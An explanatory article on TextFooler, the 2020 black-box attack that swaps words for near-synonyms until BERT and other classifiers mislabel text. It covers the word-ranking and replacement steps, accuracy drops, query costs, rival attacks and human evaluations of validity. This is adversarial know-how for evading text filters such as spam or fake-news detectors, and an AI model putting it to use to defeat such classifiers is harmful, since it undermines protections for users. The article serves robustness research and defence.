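# TextFooler: what Di Jin and colleagues found about BERT's weakness to changed words

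## What the paper tested and how TextFooler changes a text

TextFooler is a program that replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until a language model misclassifies it. The altered texts are adversarial examples, inputs changed so that a model gets them wrong although a person would still give them the original label. In its first published test, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, one of the strongest language models of the day, from around 90% to between 4% and 19%. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Is BERT Really Robust?* on five datasets for text classification, which is assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes, and two for textual entailment, which is judging whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither.

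Di Jin, then a doctoral student at MIT, and Zhijing Jin of the University of Hong Kong contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors were Joey Tianyi Zhou of A*STAR, a research agency in Singapore, and Peter Szolovits, a professor at MIT. The four posted the paper in July 2019 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2020.

In MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you* (February 2020), Di Jin gave two reasons for building an attack. The article mentions tools that rely on text classification, such as spam filters and hate-speech detectors. Jin said the consequences could be disastrous if such tools are open to deliberate attack, and that to build a defence "we need to first examine the adversarial methods." His other reason was that developers can add the altered texts, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. This practice is known as adversarial training, and Jin called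 it "a critical direction of this work".

### The models and the texts

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT at Google in two stages. During pre-training, they fed it about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original text. They then fine-tuned it for each task by adding a single output layer and adjusting all the parameters on labelled examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The resulting models set records on eleven language tasks. Jin and colleagues attacked the smaller of the two released sizes, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, after fine-tuning a separate copy for each dataset.

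For classification they also attacked two older designs, WordCNN and WordLSTM. Neither is pre-trained the way BERT is, though both start from ready-made word vectors. These are lists of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar values. WordCNN follows the design in Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). Its filters slide along the text and respond to runs of three, four or five words. A pooling step then keeps the most important responses, as *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Models for Sentence Classification* (2018) explains, and a last layer uses them to choose a label. WordLSTM processes the text one word at a time, in both directions, and keeps a running summary of the words so far.

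InferSent and ESIM replace these two in the entailment tests. InferSent, which Conneau, Kiela and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017), condenses each sentence into one vector before comparing the pair. ESIM, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), scores every word of the premise against every word of the hypothesis so that related parts line up. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) explains this step in detail.

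The seven datasets differ enormously in length:

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MR | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 20 |
| AG News | whether a news item is about world affairs, sport, business or science and technology | 43 |
| Yelp | whether a customer review is positive or negative | 152 |
| IMDB | whether a whole film review is positive or negative | 215 |
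| Fake News | whether a news article is fake | 885 |
| SNLI | entailment between sentences that derive from image captions | 8 |
| MultiNLI | entailment across speech, fiction and government reports | 11 |

The figures for SNLI and MultiNLI presumably cover only the hypothesis, because the premises shown in the paper are longer and TextFooler doesn't change them. Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts at random from each dataset and attacked those.

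Jin and colleagues wanted an adversarial example to meet three conditions besides fooling the model: people should still give it the original label, it should mean the same as the original, and it should be fluent and grammatical. They thought earlier attacks barely met all of these conditions, because those attacks misspelled or erased words or inserted phrases, and the results looked unnatural. Almost nobody had yet attacked BERT on text classification.

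All of these demands concern human readers, and a program cannot consult human readers thousands of times per text, so the paper's formal definition requires less. An altered text counts as a valid adversarial example if the model labels it differently from the original and a computed similarity score between the two texts meets a threshold. Jin and colleagues had to check afterwards, on samples, whether people would agree.

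TextFooler is a black-box attack. The attacker knows nothing about the target model's design, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and read the predicted label and its confidence scores. Most single-word changes shift the confidence scores without changing the label, so a commercial filter that returned only the label would give TextFooler almost no information for choosing its changes.

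### Ranking the words

TextFooler first finds the words that the model's decision depends on. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text to the model and records how the scores change. An attacker with access to the model's internals could instead use its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each input, but TextFooler works without that access.

Write X for the text, Y for its correct label, X∖w for the text without the word w, and F_Y for the model's confidence in label Y. If the model still answers Y after the deletion, the importance of the word is the drop in confidence:

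I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion tips the model over to some other label Z, the rise in confidence in Z counts as well:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

In an invented example, a model rates a film review as negative with confidence 0.90 and positive with 0.10. Deleting "slow" lowers the negative confidence to 0.65, so the label stays the same and "slow" scores 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25. Deleting "tedious" changes the confidences to 0.30 negative and 0.70 positive, which flips the label, so "tedious" scores (0.90 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.10) = 1.20. With only two classes, the two bracketed differences are always equal, so the formula in effect doubles the score of any word whose removal flips the label, and TextFooler tries to replace those words first.

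TextFooler ranks the words by this score, then removes stop words, common function words such as "the" and "when", from the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Programmers later copied the stop word list from the released code, and their copies also include "not", "no", "never" and "nothing". This usefully prevents the program from reversing a sentence's meaning by replacing one of those words.

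The released code departs slightly from the formula. *TextFool*, an early draft by the same four researchers, scored a word by replacing it with an "unknown word" token instead of deleting it, and a GitHub user noticed that the released code did much the same. The reply was that the difference between the two methods had been "not obvious" in a test.

### Choosing a replacement

TextFooler then looks up as many as 50 possible replacements for the most important word. These are the word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The paper sets the minimum similarity for a replacement at 0.7.

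Ordinary word vectors would be a poor source of synonyms for TextFooler because they place words used in similar contexts close together, and opposites are used in similar contexts. In one widely used set, the nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north" and "south", and "inexpensive" is close to "expensive". If an attack replaced "inexpensive" with "expensive" in a restaurant review, the correct label would change along with the model's prediction.

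Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, repaired such vectors after training, and TextFooler uses their result. They defined the distance between two words as 1 minus their cosine similarity, then shifted the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties. The first applies to antonyms less than 1 apart, the second to synonyms more than 0 apart, and the third to words that were close neighbours but have moved apart, which keeps the rest of the vocabulary roughly in place. The 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs came from existing dictionaries of word relations.

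After this treatment the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This list is far better, but not all of these words are synonyms. An expensive restaurant need not be overpriced, and "afford" is a verb. TextFooler therefore filters the candidates again. It first drops every candidate whose part of speech differs from that of the original word, which removes "afford".

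TextFooler then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new version with the original. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a pre-trained model that turns a sentence into a vector (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018, *Universal Sentence Encoder*). If the similarity of the two vectors is below a fixed threshold, TextFooler rejects the candidate. This removes words that seem like synonyms on their own but make no sense in the sentence. In one film review, TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" without this check and to "melrose spot" with it.

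If any remaining candidates change the model's label, TextFooler picks the one of those that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, then stops. If none do, it replaces the word with the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then moves on to the next word in the ranking.

In the invented review, the model starts with 0.90 confidence in the negative label. Suppose the candidates for "tedious" lower that confidence to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.58. None flips the label, so TextFooler substitutes the word that gives 0.58. Two candidates for the next word then lower the confidence to 0.45 and 0.20. Both flip the label, so TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closer in meaning to the original. That may be the one at 0.45, since the model does not have to be confident in the wrong label. If TextFooler reaches the end of the ranking without a flip, the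 attack on that text has failed. It never revisits earlier choices, so a failure does not prove that no combination of synonyms would have worked.

Here too the released program is looser than the description. TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements many published attacks, includes a version of TextFooler with comments on the original code. According to the comments, the word-similarity threshold was 0.5, not 0.7. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also give 0.5 in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The part-of-speech filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The sentence check looks at a window of 15 words and does not apply to shorter texts, which would exempt a typical SNLI hypothesis if the program measures the hypothesis alone. The code for this check also fails to divide an angle by pi, so the threshold that appears as 0.5 is really about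 0.84 on the intended scale, which makes the check stricter than it seems. If the experiments ran on this code, as the comments suggest, then the paper's results depend on a looser definition of a synonym than the one it describes.

### A film review before and after

The paper's best-known example starts with a negative sentence from the MR dataset: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the WordLSTM model changed its label to positive. People often use this example to illustrate the weakness of BERT, a different model.

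Three of the twelve words are different. "Contrived" is a criticism and "engineered" is milder, so that replacement removed a real clue. But "situations" and "totally" don't indicate whether a film is good, and the new sentence still describes the characters as "estranged from reality". Given how the algorithm works, the first two replacements, whichever they were, lowered the model's confidence without changing its label, and the last one changed the label.

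BERT made a similar mistake on an SNLI pair. The premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. The hypothesis "The child is at the beach" is neutral, because the child could be holding the ball somewhere else. When TextFooler changed the hypothesis to "The youngster is at the shore", BERT classified it as following from the premise.

The paper's prose describes TextFooler as comparing each altered sentence with the original text, but in the pseudocode, the check that accepts or rejects a candidate compares it with the previous version, which may already contain several replacements. Small shifts in meaning can therefore add up without any single step failing the check. The early draft has the same line of pseudocode, and TextAttack reproduces it. TextFooler uses the original text only at the end, to rank candidates that have already flipped the label, and it doesn't reject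 any of them at that stage. In the film review, the third new word therefore had to suit a sentence that TextFooler had already changed twice, rather than the critic's original sentence.

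## How far accuracy fell, and how few words it took

For each model they attacked, Jin and colleagues reported the share of texts it labelled correctly before the attack (original accuracy) and after it (after-attack accuracy), along with the percentage of words that TextFooler replaced. Each cell below gives the original accuracy, then the after-attack accuracy, with the percentage of replaced words in brackets.

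| Classification dataset | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | 78.0 → 2.8 (14.3) | 80.7 → 3.1 (14.9) | 86.0 → 11.5 (16.7) |
| IMDB | 89.2 → 0.0 (3.5) | 89.8 → 0.3 (5.1) | 90.9 → 13.6 (6.1) |
| Yelp | 93.8 → 1.1 (8.3) | 96.0 → 2.1 (10.6) | 97.0 → 6.6 (13.9) |
| AG News | 91.5 → 1.5 (15.2) | 91.3 → 3.8 (18.6) | 94.2 → 12.5 (22.0) |
| Fake News | 96.7 → 15.9 (11.0) | 94.0 → 16.4 (10.1) | 97.8 → 19.3 (11.7) |

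MultiNLI has two test sets, a matched set drawn from the same genres as the training data and a mismatched set drawn from other genres.

| Entailment dataset | InferSent | ESIM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 84.3 → 3.5 (18.0) | 86.5 → 5.1 (18.1) | 89.4 → 4.0 (18.5) |
| MultiNLI, matched | 70.9 → 6.7 (13.8) | 77.6 → 7.7 (14.5) | 85.1 → 9.6 (15.2) |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 69.6 → 6.9 (14.6) | 75.8 → 7.3 (14.6) | 82.1 → 8.3 (14.6) |

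Accuracy after an attack is low partly because it counts texts that the model had already misclassified. The attack success rate excludes those texts. On MR, BERT labelled 860 of 1,000 sentences correctly before the attack and 115 afterwards, so TextFooler turned 745 of 860 correct answers into errors, a success rate of 86.6%.

### Which models and texts held up best

BERT resisted the attack somewhat better than the older classifiers. On IMDB, TextFooler cut WordCNN's accuracy to 0% and BERT's to 13.6%. It also had to replace a larger share of the words to fool BERT on all five classification datasets. Jin and colleagues concluded that models with higher original accuracy are generally harder to attack.

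The SNLI results don't fit the rule that more accurate models are harder to attack. BERT started with the highest accuracy of the three models, yet the success rates work out at 95.5% against BERT, 94.1% against ESIM and 95.8% against InferSent. BERT's slight resistance to attack on reviews and news did not carry over to SNLI's eight-word hypotheses.

MR and IMDB both consist of film reviews, so comparing them shows the effect of length most clearly. TextFooler replaced 16.7% of the words in an MR sentence to fool BERT but only 6.1% in a full IMDB review. Much of a long review is plot and description, and the label probably depends on a small part of it. The longer text still needed more replacements, about 13 words for an average IMDB review compared with about 3 for an average MR sentence. Length alone doesn't determine the number of replacements, since Yelp reviews are shorter than IMDB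 reviews but took about 21 each. A Fake News article took about 100.

TextFooler had to change the largest share of words on AG News, at 22%. This may be because words throughout a news item indicate its topic.

Fake News was the hardest dataset for TextFooler. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model label a real article as fake and much harder to do the reverse, but they gave no separate figures. If half of the test articles were fake, and every article BERT still classified correctly after the attack was one of those, BERT would have caught nearly four in ten fakes. Someone trying to get false stories past a filter has to make the model label fake articles as real, which is the harder direction, so the 19.3% accuracy in the table overstates that danger.

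### Where the paper's text and tables disagree

The attack reduced BERT's accuracy to below 10% on only one of the five classification datasets, Yelp. WordCNN and WordLSTM also stayed above 10% on Fake News. These results conflict with the paper's introduction, which puts the after-attack accuracy of "almost all target models in all tasks" below 10%. A later passage gives an upper limit of 15%, except on Fake News, and this matches the table.

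Jin and colleagues write in their results section that BERT's classification accuracy fell by "about 5–7 times", and give the example of Yelp, where it fell from 95.6% to 6.8%. Their table gives 97.0% and 6.6%. Both pairs show a fall of 14 or 15 times, well outside the stated range. They also write that the attack replaced ten or fewer words per IMDB review. The average was about 8 for WordCNN, 11 for WordLSTM and 13 for BERT, so the claim fits only WordCNN.

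The paper's two accuracy figures for WordLSTM on Fake News cannot both describe the same model and the same texts. The paper reports 99.9% accuracy on the full test set of about 2,000 articles, which allows two or three errors. On the 1,000 articles sampled from that set, it reports an original accuracy of 94.0%, which means 60 errors.

Jin and colleagues repeated these slips in the conference version, which also lists 30,000 training items for AG News where the preprint has 120,000. The accuracies after attack are the same in both versions, so BERT still appears just as vulnerable. The Yelp error makes the attack sound weaker than it was. The paper's tables are safer to quote than its text.

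### What the ranking and the sentence check contribute

Jin and colleagues tested whether finding the important words mattered much, since BERT might fail whenever any fifth of the words is swapped for rough synonyms. They picked the words at random, but replaced the same share of them and chose the replacements as before.

| | MR | AG News | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT's original accuracy | 86.0 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
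| After attack, words picked at random | 68.3 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
| After attack, words picked by importance | 11.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from changing the words that most affect BERT's prediction. BERT stays fairly accurate when other words are changed, and ordinary rewording would probably lower its accuracy less than the random attack in the middle row did, because TextFooler still chose the most harmful replacement for each random word. The random attack did the most harm on SNLI, where a random pick from an eight-word sentence has a good chance of landing on an important word.

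They also removed the check that compares sentence vectors before and after each replacement, which made the attack slightly easier. BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI and from 9.6% to 7.9% on matched MultiNLI. TextFooler also needed fewer queries and slightly fewer replacements. The check therefore blocks some useful candidates, but it has very little effect on the short entailment sentences. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the sentence encoder, which is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 words. The released code's exemption for short texts may be another reason.

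The encoder's similarity scores also followed the percentage of replaced words very closely. A linear regression gave an r-squared of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that both are good measures of how much a text has changed. It also means that, on average, the similarity score adds little to a count of the replaced words.

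### The cost in queries

Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 60 queries for an SNLI pair, 166 for an MR sentence, 357 for an AG News item, 827 for a Yelp review, 1,134 for an IMDB review and 4,403 for a Fake News article. The number grows roughly in proportion to length, at about 2 to 8 queries per word. Weaker models took fewer queries because the attack stops as soon as the label flips. WordCNN, for example, took 524 on IMDB.

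A computer can easily make the number of queries TextFooler needs, but an attacker may struggle to get that many past a service that watches its traffic. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allowed TextFooler only 100 queries per text and ran it on 500 texts from each of four datasets. Its success rate against BERT was 47.1% on MR, 18.8% on AG News, 14.8% on Yelp and 7.1% on IMDB. The ranking step alone explains much of this, because it takes one query per word and so uses all 100 on an average Yelp or IMDB review before TextFooler has replaced anything. The BERT model in this test scored 96.7% on MR before the attack, over ten points more than the original one, so the MR figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the success rate clearly fell as texts got longer, and a limit on queries looks like a simple defence against this particular program.

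### Rival attacks

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler's success rates with those of three attacks from 2018. Against an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and replaced 5.1% of the words. TextBugger, an attack by Li and colleagues that also misspells words, had reached 86.7% with 6.9% of the words changed, and a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues had reached 97.0% with 14.7% changed. Against InferSent on SNLI, TextFooler reached 95.8% and the genetic attack 70.0%. Against an LSTM on Yelp, TextFooler reached 97.8% and a word-replacement attack by Kuleshov and colleagues 74.8%.

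An attack can succeed more often because it searches better or because it has looser rules about what counts as a synonym, and the comparison between TextFooler and the genetic attack doesn't separate the two. Morris and colleagues noted that the genetic attack required a word similarity of at least 0.75, while TextFooler required only 0.5. They therefore tested both search methods under identical rules, against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences.

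| Search method, with TextFooler's rules | Success rate (%) | Words replaced (%) | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler's search | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77.0 |
| Genetic search | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,225.7 |

Genetic search keeps a pool of altered texts, combines the most promising ones and changes them further, so it can recover from an early bad choice that might spoil the result of TextFooler's search. The genetic method succeeded more often and changed fewer words, but it used over 40 times as many queries. When Morris and colleagues tightened the rules, it was still slightly ahead but needed over 160 times as many. TextFooler's real advance was therefore needing far fewer queries, since its lead in success rate over the genetic attack came from the looser rules.

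The rules matter just as much for later attacks. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran two attacks that both use BERT to generate replacement words. BERT-Attack, which allows a sentence similarity as low as 0.2, succeeded on 79.4% of AG News items, while BAE, which requires at least 0.936, succeeded on 14.3%.

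By 2026 attackers could do better than TextFooler on entailment with far fewer queries. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacking model on BERT's confidence scores to learn which changes hurt BERT in particular. The attack cut BERT's accuracy to 2.03% on SNLI after an average of 13 queries, and to 0.90% on matched MultiNLI after 15. The paper compares these results with TextFooler's 2019 figures rather than a new run. The query counts exclude training, and the changes need not be synonyms or even words. In one example, the attack replaces a full stop with the letter "g". Chen and colleagues report that it altered only 5.1% of an SNLI text, against TextFooler's 18.5%. Changing one word in an eight-word hypothesis alters 12.5% of it, so they presumably measured against a longer text, perhaps one that includes the premise.

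Their table also covers attacks that see only the predicted label. Several of these cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 1.3%, using 1,000 queries each. Hiding the model's confidence scores would therefore stop TextFooler but not these attacks.

### Later runs against BERT

Hauser and colleagues closely reproduced the original result on BERT. They fine-tuned their own copies of the model and used the TextAttack version of TextFooler to attack 1,000 random texts from each of two datasets. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of AG News items and 90.5% of Yelp reviews, compared with 86.7% and 93.2% calculated from the original tables. The two Yelp figures cover slightly different texts, because Hauser and colleagues used only reviews of under 80 words, which give an attacker fewer words to change.

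This rerun confirms that the program works as its inventors reported. It used the released code's word-similarity threshold of 0.5, which is looser than the 0.7 the paper describes, so it does not show how TextFooler would perform at 0.7.

Morris and colleagues list success rates of 85.0% on IMDB, 93.2% on Yelp and 86.6% on MR. These match the rates calculated from the original tables to the decimal, so they probably come from the original outputs rather than a second test. The 91.1% in their search comparison on MR comes from a new run.

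*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the lowest success rate for a full run against BERT, 66.7%. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 78.0% to 26.0% on a dataset abbreviated as GB. BERT's weakness varies with the task, and the seven original datasets may not show the full range.

### Newer models

There is little evidence on newer models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) did not run TextFooler on the large language models they tested, and they say that such attacks rely on output scores that modern models do not expose. This fairly describes many commercial services, but it is less true of models with public weights, such as the Llama-3-70B they tested, because anyone who runs one can read its scores.

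*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports TextFooler attacks on BERT and on Flan-T5, a somewhat newer Google model with about 250 million parameters. The tests used SST-2, a set of short film-review texts with two possible labels. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while Flan-T5 stayed at 35% and never changed a correct answer. The researchers call Flan-T5 remarkably resilient, but this is weak evidence, because guessing would score about 50% on this task and both models scored below that before the attack. The test was probably also tiny, since a companion test with the same starting accuracy of 35% covered just 20 texts, seven of them correctly labelled.

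Liu and colleagues offer better, though indirect, evidence. They used TextFooler to build examples against a group of four smaller models, then gave those examples to larger ones.

| Larger model | Success on AG News (%) | Success on Yelp (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

These rates are far below the 80% to 93% that TextFooler achieved against BERT, but TextFooler did not query the larger models, so it could not search for the words that most affected their predictions. The larger models are still vulnerable to word replacement. SEP-Attack, Liu and colleagues' method, also builds its examples on other models, and it succeeded on 32% to 42% of AG News items and 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews. All three target models were well behind the best models by 2026.

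Sultana and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with PromptAttack, in which a language model adds typos, swaps in synonyms or paraphrases the text without knowing what the target model relies on. Its success rate never exceeded 1.15% on any of five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false claims. PromptAttack is more like the test with randomly picked words, which BERT also mostly withstood, than like TextFooler. When they used a language model to work out the reasons for GPT-4o's answer and rewrite the text accordingly, the success rate rose to between 47% and 97%. Some of the rewritten insults were milder, though, so part of that success may reflect a real change in content.

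None of these papers turns TextFooler directly on a leading model of 2025 or 2026.

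## What human readers made of the changed texts

To test whether people would accept the altered texts, Jin and colleagues asked them to judge 100 MR sentences that TextFooler had changed to fool WordLSTM and 100 SNLI sentences it had changed to fool BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers completed each task after passing a trial batch.

The judges rated grammar and chose labels for a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences. They also compared each altered sentence with its original and rated the two meanings as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

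| | MR | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar of the originals, out of 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered sentences, out of 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Altered sentences that got the same label as the original (%) | 92 | 85 |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

These are good scores, but the label figures have no baseline. People sometimes label even an unchanged sentence differently the second time, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

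The judges saw no classification examples made against BERT, so people did not check the examples behind the paper's best-known result, BERT's sharp drop in accuracy on reviews and news. This probably matters little for MR, because TextFooler changed nearly the same share of words to fool BERT as to fool WordLSTM. It matters more for AG News, where TextFooler replaced more words and the average sentence similarity was only 0.57, compared with 0.67 for the MR sentences the judges saw.

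Jin and colleagues also described what went wrong in the poorer examples. Some replacements fit a different sense of the word, such as "testify" for "shows" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another. Others broke the grammar, such as changing "is biking" to "is motorcycle". In entailment, a replacement can also change the correct answer. If the premise describes a kid running, changing the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" means it no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy. A model that then switches its answer to neutral is right, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

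### Whether people still gave the right label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks, including TextFooler. The attacks targeted DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, using film and business reviews of up to 50 words. People correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals as positive or negative and 85.9% of TextFooler's versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. DistilBERT had misclassified all of those altered reviews. For two of the other attacks, people labelled only 55.4% correctly, little better than guessing.

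The TextFooler figure is based on 192 ratings, too few to detect a drop of less than about five or six points at the strict significance level the researchers used, so a smaller drop is quite possible. More than three quarters of the ratings were of texts with over 20% of the words replaced, which is more than TextFooler usually needs to replace in a review. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the share of words replaced and correct labelling, so the result probably also holds for texts with fewer words replaced.

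In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) filled the gap in the original evaluation by collecting human labels for texts that TextFooler had changed to fool BERT. They used IMDB reviews and pairs of Quora questions, which have to be judged as asking the same thing or not. Three crowd workers labelled each text, and the majority decided its label.

| Task | Originals labelled correctly (%) | TextFooler's versions (%) |
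| --- | --- | --- |
| Short reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| IMDB reviews, Shao and colleagues | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Quora question pairs, Shao and colleagues | 85.0 | 71.5 |

A loss of three or four points on reviews cannot explain why BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, so most of that fall is a real failure by BERT. The Quora result is much worse for TextFooler, and Shao and colleagues mostly blame poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". A review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, but changing one noun can change whether two questions match or a hypothesis follows. The entailment results against BERT are therefore less trustworthy than the review results.

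Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, compared six attacks and concluded that TextFooler was generally the best on all their criteria for text quality. Crowd workers rated texts from the top three. On short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases, and the workers found its texts slightly more natural than the originals. But Xu and colleagues let it change at most seven words, and the classifier they attacked, an LSTM, still labelled about 70% of the reviews correctly. TextFooler's texts may well have been better because it did not have to push accuracy close to zero. All three attacks sometimes reversed the sentiment of a review, which Xu and colleagues describe as a way to "cheat".

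### Whether the meaning survived

Changing words in a review can alter its meaning without changing whether it is positive or negative. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a mildly entertaining 77 minutes" to "a marginally comical 77 minutes", and BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative. Most readers would probably still take the new phrase as faint praise, but it calls the film comical, which the critic did not.

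Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks on BERT from each of IMDB, Yelp and MR, showed each altered text beside its original, and asked ten crowd workers whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Morris and colleagues proposed 4, or "agree", as the lowest acceptable average.

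This looks far worse than the 0.91 in the original paper, partly because Jin and colleagues asked whether two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Their own survey may have pushed ratings the other way, because it highlighted the differences on screen. It also had no easy test questions to weed out careless workers, whose answers would pull an average towards the middle. In the same kind of survey, though, texts from a stricter attack averaged about 4, so raters could recognise preserved meaning when the changes were small enough.

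Dyrmishi and colleagues got a similar result with different people. They asked whether TextFooler's version kept the meaning of the original, and the average answer was 2.47 on a scale where 2 meant "somehow", 3 "almost" and 4 "yes". This was the third-best score among the nine attacks. Participants in both surveys, though asked differently worded questions, judged that TextFooler's changes usually damage the meaning to some extent.

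Some substitutions change the meaning of a text enough to change its correct label. TextFooler changed a description of a film from "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT switched from negative to positive, which is at least defensible for the new wording. TextFooler's list of words to leave unchanged includes "not" but evidently omits "hardly".

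### Whether readers noticed the changes

Morris and colleagues also showed crowd workers a mix of original and altered MR sentences and asked which ones a computer had changed. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They identified 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues got similar results, with participants suspecting 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 21.4% of the originals. Participants also rated TextFooler's texts less clear than the originals, with scores of 2.72 and 3.44 out of 4.

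Bad grammar is one likely sign that a text has been altered. Using an automatic grammar checker, Morris and colleagues found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of the texts they tested. The errors included phrases such as "a grates, lanky flick". The share was 61.2% on Yelp and 52.8% on IMDB, but only 28.3% on MR and 26.7% on SNLI. A long review gives TextFooler more chances to make a mistake. Jin and colleagues had their judges rate grammar only on MR and SNLI, so they missed the datasets where the problem was worst.

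How much awkward wording matters depends on what the changed text is for. A scammer needs readers to trust the message, so an awkward one may fail even if it gets past the spam filter. A researcher testing whether BERT understands a review needs only a text that people can still label correctly.

### The estimate that 4% of attacks are valid

Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge individual word replacements from four attacks on BERT, 100 per attack. The workers saw each replacement highlighted in a fragment of about 11 words, and five of them rated it from 1 to 7 on whether it preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements averaged above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree", compared with 13%, 7% and 3% for the other three attacks.

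They then estimated how many whole texts would pass, counting a text as valid only if every replacement in it passes. Write q for the share of single replacements that pass and p(i) for the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. The share of valid attacks is then:

p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

Suppose 10 out of 100 successful attacks change one word, 20 change two and 70 change five. With q at 0.24, the formula gives 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 valid texts with one change, 20 × 0.24² = 1.2 with two, and 70 × 0.24⁵ = 0.06 with five. The total is about 3.6%. Hauser and colleagues used the real numbers of changes and got about 4%.

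The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, but they probably aren't. Good replacements will cluster in texts that have many words with close synonyms, so more texts should pass than the formula predicts. If each text contained only good replacements or only bad ones, around 24% of texts could pass.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think their estimate is, if anything, too generous. They expect readers to be less forgiving of several changes together than of each one alone. They also note that TextFooler's last replacement tends to be the mildest, because it then picks the candidate that keeps the sentence most similar. The second argument holds for texts with many changes, but nearly all the valid texts in the calculation have only one or two. When TextFooler changes a single word, that word is also the last, so the replacement should pass more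 than 24% of the time.

The requirement that every replacement pass matters even more than the assumption of independence. Under it, one odd word makes a 40-word news item invalid, even if any reader can see that the item is about sport. The 4% is a rough estimate of how many texts keep their full meaning, and it is compatible with people labelling 85.9% of the altered reviews correctly. It does not mean that BERT classified the other 96% correctly.

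### Why the filters miss poor replacements

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) traced the problem to the list of candidate replacements. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, they looked up the 30 nearest neighbours in the same word vectors and checked them against WordNet, a database that groups synonyms by sense. On average, a list contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in another sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. WordNet's groups are small, so some of the remaining 27 may still be acceptable, but good candidates are scarce.

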